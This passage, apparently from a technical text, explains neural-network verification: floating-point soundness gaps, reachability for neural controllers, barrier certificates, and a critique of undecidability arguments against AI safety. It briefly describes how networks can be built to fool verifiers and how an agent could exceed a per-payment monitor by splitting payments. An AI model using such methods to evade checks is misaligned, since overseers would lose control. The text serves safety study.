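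Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that does not hold for the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, from *practical soundness*, which concerns the network as it runs on a real machine. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them.

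Suppose a unit in such a network adds 10^8, 1 and −10^8 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Near 10^8, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds to 10^8, and adding from left to right gives 0. Adding 10^8 and −10^8 first gives 1. A later layer can use the sum to switch between harmless and harmful behaviour. A verifier that uses careful interval arithmetic can still miss this. If it adds the large numbers first, it obtains the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that the deployed network computes.

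An attacker has to build such a network deliberately. The worked network has no large weights, and its two subtractions in 32-bit arithmetic add an error of less than 0.000001, which is far too small to raise its true maximum of 0.5 to 0.6. If developers compile a small controller network to C with a fixed order of operations, they can bound its rounding errors as Astrée does for a digital filter. This is harder when a graphics library chooses the order, because the order can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues argue that covering every possible order also takes much more computation.

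Some verifiers use a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The example network has a slope of at most 1, so changing x by 0.1 can change y by at most 0.1. This no longer holds exactly when the arithmetic is rounded, a case that *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses.

### Proofs that another program can check

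A verifier can supply evidence for a proof, just as it supplies an input as evidence for a violation. For the worked network, the evidence would consist of two cases:

- if x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b ≥ 0, so y = a − b ≤ 0;
- if x ≥ 0, then a = x and b ≥ x − 0.5, so y = a − b ≤ 0.5.

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every x, that each inequality follows from the definition of a ReLU, and that adding the inequalities gives the stated bound. It can do this with exact fractions. As with Verasco's guessed invariants, only the check has to be correct, so the verifier can find the cases with fast, approximate arithmetic.

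Isac, Katz and colleagues presented a verifier that produces such proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method. A proof needs evidence for every case left after branch and bound splits the problem, so it can become very long. The organisers of VNN-COMP called mandatory proofs a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026.

Checkable proofs would expose a bug like those SoundnessBench tests for, but they don't remove the gap that Szász and colleagues describe. A checker that uses exact fractions confirms a statement about the network over real numbers. Applying that statement to the deployed network still requires a bound on the rounding errors of the machine that runs it.

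## Verifying a neural controller in a feedback loop

The ACAS Xu properties concern a network's advice at a single moment, but each piece of advice changes how the aircraft moves and therefore the network's next inputs. The controller and the physical system it acts on and measures form a **feedback loop**, or closed loop. Engineers call the physical system the *plant*. Let x_t be the plant's state at clock tick t, π the network, and f the plant's response over one tick. Then

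x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)),

or g(x_t) for short. Given a set I of starting states, a set A of bad states and a set G of goal states, a specification can require two things over T ticks, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define them:

- **avoid**: for every x₀ in I and every t from 0 to T, x_t is not in A;
- **reach**: for every x₀ in I, there is some t from 0 to T for which x_t is in G.

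If T is fixed, the loop unrolls into loop-free code, with T copies of the network alternating with T copies of the plant. When the network uses ReLUs and the plant's response is piecewise linear, an algorithm can decide both requirements exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact sets of reachable states for loops in which one recurrent ReLU network is the controller and another approximates the plant. Exact analysis becomes harder as the unrolled code grows, and a network with 100 ReLUs unrolled over 50 ticks already gives 5,000 of them. Zhang and Xu's method can also relax some ReLUs to keep the computation manageable.

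### Loops that run for ever

Without a limit on T, the question is undecidable. If the plant only stores the network's last output, the loop is a recurrent network, which can simulate a two-counter machine. That simulation needs unbounded counters, but the question remains undecidable even when the state is bounded, as a real plant's position and speed are. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) shows that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map of two variables can carry out any computation.

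A ReLU network can compute a piecewise-linear map only if the map is continuous, so the pieces must join without jumps. The following version of the simulation meets that condition. As in Minsky's proof, it splits a Turing machine's tape into two stacks of bits. It stores a stack with bits b₁, b₂, … from the top down as the number

s = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + …

An empty stack is 0. A stack with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1, and no stack lies in the gaps between these ranges. Two ReLUs can therefore read the top bit:

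top(s) = max(0, 4s − 2) − max(0, 4s − 3).

Popping a bit turns s into 4s − 2·top(s) − 1, and pushing a bit b turns it into (s + 2b + 1)/4. For example, the stack 1, 0, with 1 on top, is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Popping it gives 3.25 − 2 − 1 = 0.25, which encodes the stack that holds only 0.

The loop needs only two state variables. One encodes the right-hand stack, and the other is 2q + s, where s encodes the left-hand stack and q is the number of the machine's current instruction. Each combination of an instruction and the top bits of the two stacks has its own rectangle in the plane, and within each rectangle a step of the machine is linear. Because gaps separate the rectangles, a continuous piecewise-linear map can match the machine's step on all of them, and some ReLU network computes that map. If the bad states are the rectangles of the stopping instruction, the loop reaches a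 bad state exactly when the machine halts.

Reachability can be undecidable even for a single network. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes Sontag's result that there is a neural network with fixed integer weights for which no algorithm can determine, for every rational starting point, whether the network's state ever reaches zero.

What is known about decidability also depends on the number of state variables. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) states that reachability for piecewise-linear maps is known to be undecidable with two or more variables. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) describes the one-variable case as a longstanding open problem, even for maps with only two pieces. Few plants have only one state variable, since even a cart on a rail has both a position and a speed.

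### Enclosing the motion tick by tick

Most verifiers for neural controllers fix a horizon and over-approximate. The **reachable set** R_t contains every state the loop can be in at tick t, given the starting set I. A tool computes enclosures E₀, E₁, and so on, with

E₀ ⊇ I and E_{t+1} ⊇ g(E_t).

Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove by induction that this method is sound in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. E₀ contains R₀, and if E_t contains R_t, then E_{t+1} contains g(E_t), which contains g(R_t) = R_{t+1}. If no enclosure touches A, the loop avoids the bad states. If some enclosure lies entirely inside G, every run reaches the goal. Otherwise the tool returns "unknown". Even with exact enclosures, the goal test can fail when every run reaches the goal, because it requires all runs to be in G at the same tick.

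For a plant that moves continuously, each tick takes four steps:

- bound the network's commands over E_t, usually by bound propagation;
- enclose the plant's motion while the command stays fixed until the next tick;
- check the states along the way, as well as those at the tick, against A;
- pass the final set on as E_{t+1}.

Most tools enclose the motion by replacing each smooth function with a Taylor polynomial and a bound on its error. A Taylor polynomial is accurate near one point, but the tool needs accuracy over a whole set. Xie and Alanwar use 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 as an example. Its Taylor series around zero is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, and at x = 1 the term of degree 10 has a magnitude of almost 10 million. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the function's true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree spreads its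 error over the whole interval, and its enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

### How errors accumulate

Even a tiny excess at each tick can become large, because the next tick starts from the enlarged set. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45° per tick, and the starting set is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). After eight ticks, every state is back where it started. A tool that stores each set as an upright box must enclose the tilted square after the first tick in a box √2 ≈ 1.41 times as wide as the original. At the next tick, it rotates this whole box, including the corners that no run can reach, and encloses the result in a larger box. After eight ticks, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set and has 256 times the area.

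This is the **wrapping effect**. Shorter ticks make it worse here. With rotations of 1°, each box is only cos 1° + sin 1° ≈ 1.0173 times as wide as the last, but a full turn takes 360 rotations, so the final box is about 480 times as wide as it should be.

Tools avoid much of this by storing sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope contains every point that can be reached from a centre point by adding given arrows, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. The square has two arrows, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the arrows rotates the square exactly, so eight rotations return the original set. But each nonlinear step adds arrows to cover its error, and the tool must eventually merge some of them, which brings back part of the wrapping effect.

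Errors also grow quickly when a tool does not track how the command depends on the state. Suppose the plant is x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t and the network computes u_t = −0.5x_t, so the state halves at every tick. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten ticks, the enclosure reaches ±57.7, while the true set shrinks to about ±0.001. Linear relaxation bounds u by linear functions of x. Here those bounds are exact, so it gives x + u = 0.5x. A tool that bounds the network precisely but passes on only an interval of commands may fail to prove that a good controller works.

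### Keeping a safe distance

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verifiers for continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its benchmarks, an adaptive cruise control. The state is the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. Every 0.1 s, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration command.

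The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the car behind starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The gap is therefore at least 90 − 11 = 79 m. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the gap must stay at or above

10 + 1.4·v,

where v is the speed of the car behind. At the start, this is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m, which leaves a margin of at least 26.72 m.

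All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this requirement in 0.12 to 3.2 s, but it is an easy test of the network. In the worst case, the lead car travels about 139 m in those 5 s. If the car behind kept going at 30.2 m/s, it would travel 151 m, leaving a gap of about 79 + 139 − 151 = 67 m. The tools therefore mainly have to show that the network doesn't make the car accelerate. A steady command of about 1 m/s² would violate the requirement.

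The proof stops at 5 s, before the harder part of the problem. A car that kept its speed would not break the rule until about 6.6 s, and at 5 s the lead car is still moving at about 23 m/s, so the proof doesn't show that the network brakes in time.

### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, several of which have more than one variant. These are the running times of three of the tools on some of them:

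| Benchmark | State variables | Network (hidden layers × neurons) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

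Both navigation networks steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal, but one was trained on single states and the other on sets of states. Training on sets cut CORA's verification time from 412 s to 2 s, much as certified training helps with image classifiers.

The tools also refuted some specifications, for example in VerticalCAS, a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu. One aircraft descends towards another 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical gap must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration that the advice allows, the requirement holds for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but fails for 25.5 and 28.5.

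These failures provide little information about the networks. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even at that acceleration, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and is descending at 25.5 feet per second would be 108.9 feet above it after one second and 99.5 feet after two, so no advice could have satisfied the specification. The aircraft are also still more than 20 seconds apart horizontally at that point, so the violation isn't a collision.

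No tool proved the docking specification, which limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but a thin margin probably contributes too. The highest starting speed is 0.396, and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% already fails. JuliaReach did prove the specification with the range of starting speeds halved.

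The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on the same 12 benchmarks a year before Sasaki and colleagues did. For the four tools that returned, Sasaki and colleagues found essentially the same proofs and refutations. The main progress was that JuliaReach ran faster.

### The model of time

The fourth tool, immrax, models each network as updating its command continuously. Under this model, the single-pendulum controller fails its specification, but the other three tools prove that it meets the specification when it updates every 0.05 s. Both results are correct because they concern different feedback loops.

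Akinwande and colleagues' tool CLIPPER uses another model, which replaces continuous motion with one straight-line step per tick (forward Euler). They tested it on nine of the 2025 systems. CLIPPER represents the network and the plant over all ticks as one large computation. It first encloses the states tick by tick in boxes. Where a box is too wide to prove the requirement, it computes linear bounds in terms of the starting state, which preserve the link between states and commands. It can also apply branch and bound to both the network's neurons and the states at intermediate ticks.

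By the paper's count, CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances. Four of the 12 specifications are false in the Euler model, and for those, "solved" means only that the tool computed enclosures. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that the paper lists as true. CORA solved eight instances, immrax solved seven, and CROWN-Reach and two older tools solved four each. No tool solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking instance.

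CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle (13 s against 79 s) and on both navigation networks. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason, because these vehicles rotate the reachable set as they turn, and CORA's zonotopes follow the rotation while CLIPPER reports boxes.

The Euler model can differ considerably from the physical system. The benchmark TORA has a cart on a spring, and apart from a weak coupling to a rotating weight, the cart's position x₁ and speed x₂ follow

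x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁.

The real cart oscillates with a constant amplitude. An Euler step of length δ multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²). For δ = 0.5 s this factor is 1.118, so ten steps roughly triple the amplitude. This growth probably explains why two TORA specifications are true in the competition but false in the Euler model.

CLIPPER reportedly proves a third TORA specification, which requires x₁ to stay between −2 and 2 with δ = 1 s. However, this specification is false for the model as Akinwande and colleagues describe it. If we ignore the weak coupling, three Euler steps from x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = −0.65 take x₁ to 0, −1.3 and −2.6. With the coupling included, x₁ falls below −2.3 on the third step from every permitted start, whatever the network does. The tools may have used shorter steps than the paper states. If they didn't, the proof is wrong and seven specifications are true,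 of which CLIPPER proved five.

### Small networks and small starting sets

The competition's networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, whereas α,β-CROWN can verify some image classifiers with millions of weights. The networks also receive the state as a few exact numbers, not as camera images. Even so, the tools can fail on high-frequency control, because each tick adds error. Balancing a pole on a cart for 10 s, with a tick every 0.02 s, takes 500 ticks. CORA proved the specification for this task only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or under 3% of its volume.

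JuliaReach had to shrink the quadrotor's starting set much further, from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of six variables, leaving a trillionth of its volume. CROWN-Reach kept the full set but split it into 1,024 boxes.

Some starting sets are already small. In the unicycle benchmark, each position coordinate varies by 0.05, the heading by 0.01 radians and the speed by 0.01. Covering a 10 × 10 area, all headings, and speeds within a range of 1 would require 200 × 200 × 628 × 100 ≈ 2.5 billion such sets. At 7 s each, the computation would take over 500 years on one machine, assuming the specification held everywhere. Tools can run these computations in parallel and use larger sets where the margin is wide, but a result for one small set covers only a tiny part of normal operation.

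### Certificates for unlimited time

An inductive invariant can prove that a loop is safe for ever, as it does for an ordinary control program. Control engineers usually describe the invariant with a function. A **barrier certificate** is a function B such that:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I;
- B(x) > 0 for every x in A;
- B(g(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

The first and third conditions make the region where B ≤ 0 an inductive invariant, and the second excludes bad states from it. Feret's ellipse for the digital filter is such an invariant, with B = √Q − 6.13.

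A **Lyapunov function** V also shows that the state settles at a target x*. Li and colleagues give the conditions:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

V acts like a store of energy that drains away at every tick. A small loop illustrates both kinds of certificate. The plant is x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, which drifts away from zero by itself, and the actuator can only deliver commands between −1 and 1. This network computes −x and cuts it off at those limits:

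u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1).

Suppose the loop starts with |x| ≤ 3 and must never reach |x| ≥ 4.5. The function B(x) = |x| − 4 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −1 on the starting states and at least 0.5 on the bad ones. The third condition needs three cases:

- if |x| ≤ 1, then u = −x and the next state is 0.2x, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2];
- if 1 ≤ x ≤ 4, then u = −1 and the next state is 1.2x − 1, which lies in [0.2, 3.8];
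- if −4 ≤ x ≤ −1, the next state lies in [−3.8, −0.2] by symmetry.

So |x| never exceeds 4, however long the loop runs, and the proof examines only one tick.

V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function for the same loop as long as |x| < 5, because 1.2x − 1 is less than x for x < 5. At x = 5, the actuator can only just hold the state still, and above that the state grows without bound. A Lyapunov proof therefore also needs a region that the state can't leave. Checking that V falls throughout a box isn't enough, since a run could leave the box while V is still falling. The usual choice is a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies inside the box, which here could be |x| ≤ 4.

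To check such a condition automatically, Li and colleagues write it as an inequality over a box, for example V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0. The formula contains the plant, the controller and V together, and α,β-CROWN proves it by bounding and splitting as for a single network. Near the target, both V(x) and V(g(x)) approach zero, so any error in the bounds makes the strict inequality unprovable. One of their examples therefore checks a condition equivalent to

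V(g(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001.

This guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, provided the state stays in the box. Settling that close to the target is good enough for most engineering purposes.

People can rarely write down a suitable V or B for a neural controller, so they often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Li and colleagues describe a cycle in which the verifier searches for a state that violates the conditions, and training continues with that state added to the examples. Only the final check has to be sound, as with the invariants an analyser guesses. The cycle may never produce a valid certificate, even if the loop is safe.

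*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that certificates are often hard to compute. Checking a certificate involves only one tick, but the check has to cover the whole region where the loop operates, not just a small starting set. The number of grid cells needed to cover that region can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, although branch and bound needs far fewer where the margin is wide. In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues trained and verified controllers with Lyapunov functions for systems that included a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, which has six state variables, compared with twelve for the competition's quadrotor.

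Some safe loops have no certificate of a given kind. Suppose the plant is piecewise linear and every safe loop had a barrier certificate in the form of a ReLU network with rational weights. An algorithm could then run the loop from its starting state while checking every such network exactly, one at a time. Either the run would reach a bad state or the search would find a certificate, so the algorithm would decide safety for every such loop, which is impossible.

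## The argument that undecidability makes learned systems unverifiable

Some writers on AI conclude from Rice's theorem that nobody can assure the safety of a learned system. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Safe behaviour is a nontrivial semantic property, because some programs behave safely and others don't.
2. An AI system is a program.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a nontrivial semantic property for every program.
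4. Therefore, nobody can assure that an AI system is safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because it is about particular systems and Rice's theorem is about an algorithm that must handle all of them.

### Published versions

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. The paper assumes a procedure Harm(R, D) that decides whether program R harms humans when run on input D, then considers a program that simulates a Turing machine T on some input and afterwards does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly when T halts on that input, so Harm would solve the halting problem. The proof is the same as the earlier one about division by zero, with a harmful act in place of `1 / 0`.

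In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume that a *judge function* can tell whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They claim that no program can decide whether "an arbitrary AI system will always satisfice such a judge function". They call "arbitrary" the key word and reject the conclusion that nobody can build a provably safe system.

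*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) comes closer to that conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But he argues that no fully general system that is free to rewrite itself can be certified as permanently safe.

### One program and all programs

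For any single program, either the algorithm that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, and a proof can show which. Astrée proved the A340's flight-control software free of runtime errors, although no algorithm can decide that property for every program. It could do this because its designers concentrated on one family of programs and allowed the analyser to raise false alarms.

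Alfonseca and colleagues reject this way out for a superintelligent machine. They argue that such a machine must be able to run any computation, so restricted classes of programs are of no use. But a program that can run any computation may still have properties that are easy to prove:

```
repeat for ever:
    read the sensors
    c = the latest result of any computation at all
    rudder = max(-30, min(30, c))
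```

Suppose the computation runs for a few steps on each pass and can affect the rest of the program only through `c`. With unlimited memory, it could simulate any Turing machine, but an interval analysis can still prove from the last line alone that `rudder` stays between −30 and 30.

Alfonseca and colleagues also write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This claim overlooks sound verifiers, which can answer "unknown" instead of wrongly declaring a machine safe.

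Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems give a stronger version of the argument, because they imply that some individual programs are safe but have no proof of safety. Suppose a program searches through all proofs from the usual axioms of mathematics and divides by zero if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program never divides by zero, but this has no proof from those axioms. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. But some unanswerable questions about a system have no bearing on its safety. For example, many questions about c in the rudder program are unanswerable, but none of them affects the limit on the rudder.

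### Better arguments for pessimism

Flight-control programmers choose every line of their code, whereas the developers of a neural network choose its architecture and training data, and training sets the weights. If a verifier can't prove the network safe, its developers have no specific line to rewrite. They can still keep the network small, put a limiter after it, or use certified training to make it easier to verify. Certified training can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for the image classifiers.

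A sound verifier might also answer "unknown" for every system that matters. This is consistent with Rice's theorem but doesn't follow from it, so whether it happens is an empirical question. The evidence is encouraging for small networks, since tools have settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems. These results are little evidence about language models, which are much larger. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, while VGGNet-16, a large network by the standards of the verification competition, has 138 million.

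Agents raise a further difficulty. An agent is typically a language model that a program calls repeatedly, feeding back the results of its actions. Melo and colleagues point out that the software limits each call to a fixed number of steps, so every call ends, but the loop that makes the calls may never end. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up. If it approves any payment of up to €1,000, an agent can spend €50,000 in fifty payments.

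As with other feedback loops, no algorithm can decide safety for every agent of this kind. But the developer can make the payment software keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take the total above €5,000. "The total is at most €5,000" is then an inductive invariant, so it holds however long the agent runs and whatever the model requests.

The premise that safety is a semantic property is also open to question. Rice's theorem applies only to precisely defined properties, such as "the total never exceeds €5,000", and "the agent never harms anyone" is not precise enough. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's language contains an explicitly harmful operation, and Melo and colleagues assume a finished judge function. If nobody can define harm, the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the developer also has no property to prove.

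### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can determine for every program whether a modification leaves the truth of a safety property unchanged. He infers that no algorithm can predict whether a program will stay safe, even if we know it is safe now.

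His own example shows that this inference is mistaken. The property is "gives an answer for every input", and Φ changes each program so that it can answer only the input 0, so no modified program has the property. If we know that the current version has it, we can be certain that the next version won't. The only undecidable question left is whether the current version has the property, which Rice's theorem already covers.

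Developers can also restrict what a system may change. If the rudder program can rewrite its computation but not its last line, the 30° limit holds after any number of modifications. Alternatively, the system can require a proof about each new version before switching to it, and keep the old version if the verifier returns "unknown". Gumbau Mezquita discusses both kinds of restriction and counts them as sacrifices, because the system forgoes some safe improvements. Those improvements could be large, but forgoing them doesn't make certification impossible.

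Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that only observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. If the verifier tries inputs 0 to 1,000, a system can behave perfectly on those and fail from 1,001 onwards. The theorem is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to an analyser that reads the program and covers all inputs at once, as interval analysis does.

He also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that the supervisor would then need its own supervisor, and so on indefinitely. Melo and colleagues similarly claim that establishing a property of one computer requires a much larger computer. But a verifier doesn't have to reproduce everything the system does. A small program can check a proof found by a far more capable one, and Astrée analysed the A340's software on an ordinary PC.

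### Building from verified parts

Melo and colleagues propose that developers make safety a consequence of a system's architecture. Developers would start with a finite set of components that have a property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every system built from these has the property, and an algorithm can list all such systems. For example, if the property is that an output lies between −30 and 30, averaging two outputs preserves it, but adding them doesn't, since 20 + 20 = 40.

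Their main example of such a property is halting. Each layer of an ordinary network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. They offer no comparable set of operations for alignment. Instead, they suggest running the judge function on every output and substituting a fixed, harmless output whenever the function rejects one. This works for any model that always halts, but they concede that somebody must first define the judge function.

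Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to be guaranteed to halt, and claim that its other properties then become decidable. Halting alone isn't enough, because whether a program ever divides by zero is undecidable even for programs that halt on every input. The claim holds if the inputs also have a fixed size, as they assume for neural networks, because L bits of input give only 2^L cases. ACAS Xu's five 32-bit inputs give 2^160 cases, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Verifiers settled the ACAS Xu problems by computing bounds that cover many inputs at once. Engineers can also verify programs that are meant to run forever, such as flight-control software.

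Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal on different grounds. An algorithm can check a property on one finite machine, but Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every property expressible in first-order logic, whether it holds on finite machines of all sizes. This is true, but some properties can still have easy proofs that cover every size, such as the limit on the rudder, which holds however much memory the computer has.

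Melo and colleagues suggest making a system halt by giving it a reward that falls over time, such as R − e^(0.1t). If R never exceeds 100, the reward is negative after about 46 time units, whatever the system achieves. But this stops the system only if it pursues the reward its designers set, which is the very thing in doubt for a learned system. They also suggest using a step counter to cut the system off, which doesn't depend on the system's goals.

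### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a more ambitious programme with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what is uncertain;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

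Verifiers for neural controllers already work this way, using the plant's equations as the world model and the set of bad states as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to much more powerful systems. Above some level of risk, they would require developers to demonstrate safety, as in other safety-critical industries. They argue that such systems could remain competitive.

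Critics doubt that anyone can build the world models. One proposed application is a machine that synthesises DNA only with a proof that the risk of harm is below a set bound. Such a proof would have to cover what an unfamiliar virus does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the biology needed as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to check that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

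Defenders reply that engineers already build reliable bridges with simplified models and design rules, and that a tool could prove a new design follows those rules. Critics answer that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. An AI system optimizing for collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls. The proof would be correct, but the rules would be an inadequate specification of a safe bridge.

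Some defenders have the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, for example by proving that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys. This is closer to existing verification because engineers can specify the device and the forbidden outcome. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of generally capable systems.

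Researchers have built something much more modest than the programme. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof covers only the extracted code, so a developer would have to run that code instead of the network or prove that the two agree. Addition also has an unusually simple specification. The feedback loops in the 2026 verification competition are more realistic, but their networks are small, and engineers can write down the plants' equations.

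### Verifiers that must accept any system

Rice's theorem is an obstacle for anyone who can't choose which program to verify. No tool can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a precisely defined safety property, so a regulator can't count on having one that works for any AI system a company submits. The regulator can still require each company to supply a proof and refuse approval without one, although this means rejecting some safe systems. Aviation authorities already place the burden of evidence on the developer.

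Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) found in their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, that some impossibility theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. The argument from Rice's theorem assumes that a verifier must accept every program and always give a definite answer. Without that assumption, the argument gives developers a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show whether a particular learned system can be proved safe. That depends on how the system was built, how precise the available tools are, and whether anyone can state what the system must do.

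## Controllers whose correct behaviour nobody can write down

The adaptive cruise control in the verification competition had to keep a gap of at least 10 + 1.4v metres to the car ahead. Anyone who knows the gap and the speed v can check this without looking at the network. A **compact specification** is a requirement like this one, which is short enough for people to state and can be checked independently of the controller.

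No one has a compact specification for a network that must brake for pedestrians when its only input is a camera image. Even for grey images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are 256^1024 ≈ 10^2466 possible images, and nobody knows a formula that picks out those showing a pedestrian. A rule about upright shapes would miss a crouching child and accept a life-size figure on a poster. A second network trained to recognise pedestrians could serve as the definition, but it would be as large as the first and might make the same mistakes. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) discusses the similar problem of defining all images that show a car 5 m ahead, which depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

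Controllers differ in how much of their behaviour engineers can specify:

- **The full function.** The network in the earlier feedback loop had to compute −x and cut it off at −1 and 1. That one line leaves nothing out.
- **Only some safety limits.** The cruise-control formula rules out tailgating, but a car that never leaves its parking space also satisfies it. The ten ACAS Xu properties are limits of this kind too.
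- **Neither.** For the pedestrian network, nobody can write down the right answer or even a useful limit in terms of pixels.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing specification. Some describe only the network, and others describe the vehicle, with a model in place of the camera.

### Local robustness

Local robustness can be proved using a labelled image, without a definition of a pedestrian. If the proof succeeds, the network's answer matches the label, and the label is right for the whole region around the image, then the network is right throughout that region.

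A network can be robust and wrong. One that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. A network can also be right and robust at every labelled input but wrong elsewhere. Suppose the only input x is a pedestrian's height in the image, from 0 to 100 pixels, and the car should brake when x is at least 50. The network computes

```
a = max(0, x - 70)
b = max(0, x - 90)
score = a - 5*b
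```

and brakes if the score is positive. The labelled examples are x = 20 (don't brake) and x = 80 (brake). For x between 18 and 22 the score is 0, and for x between 78 and 82 it lies between 8 and 12. The network is therefore correct and robust around both examples. But it brakes only when x is between 70 and 95, so it drives on towards pedestrians who are 50 to 70 pixels tall, and towards the nearest ones, who are 95 or more. The two proofs cover 8 of the 100 units.

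In this example, a few more labelled inputs would expose the mistakes. Real images have thousands of input values, and ordinary changes in a scene fall outside the small regions that verifiers can handle. Shifting a white runway line by one pixel may turn some pixels from black to white, a change of 255 steps, whereas the CIFAR-10 proofs allowed at most 8. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that proofs about noise don't cover skid marks on the runway or changes in lighting.

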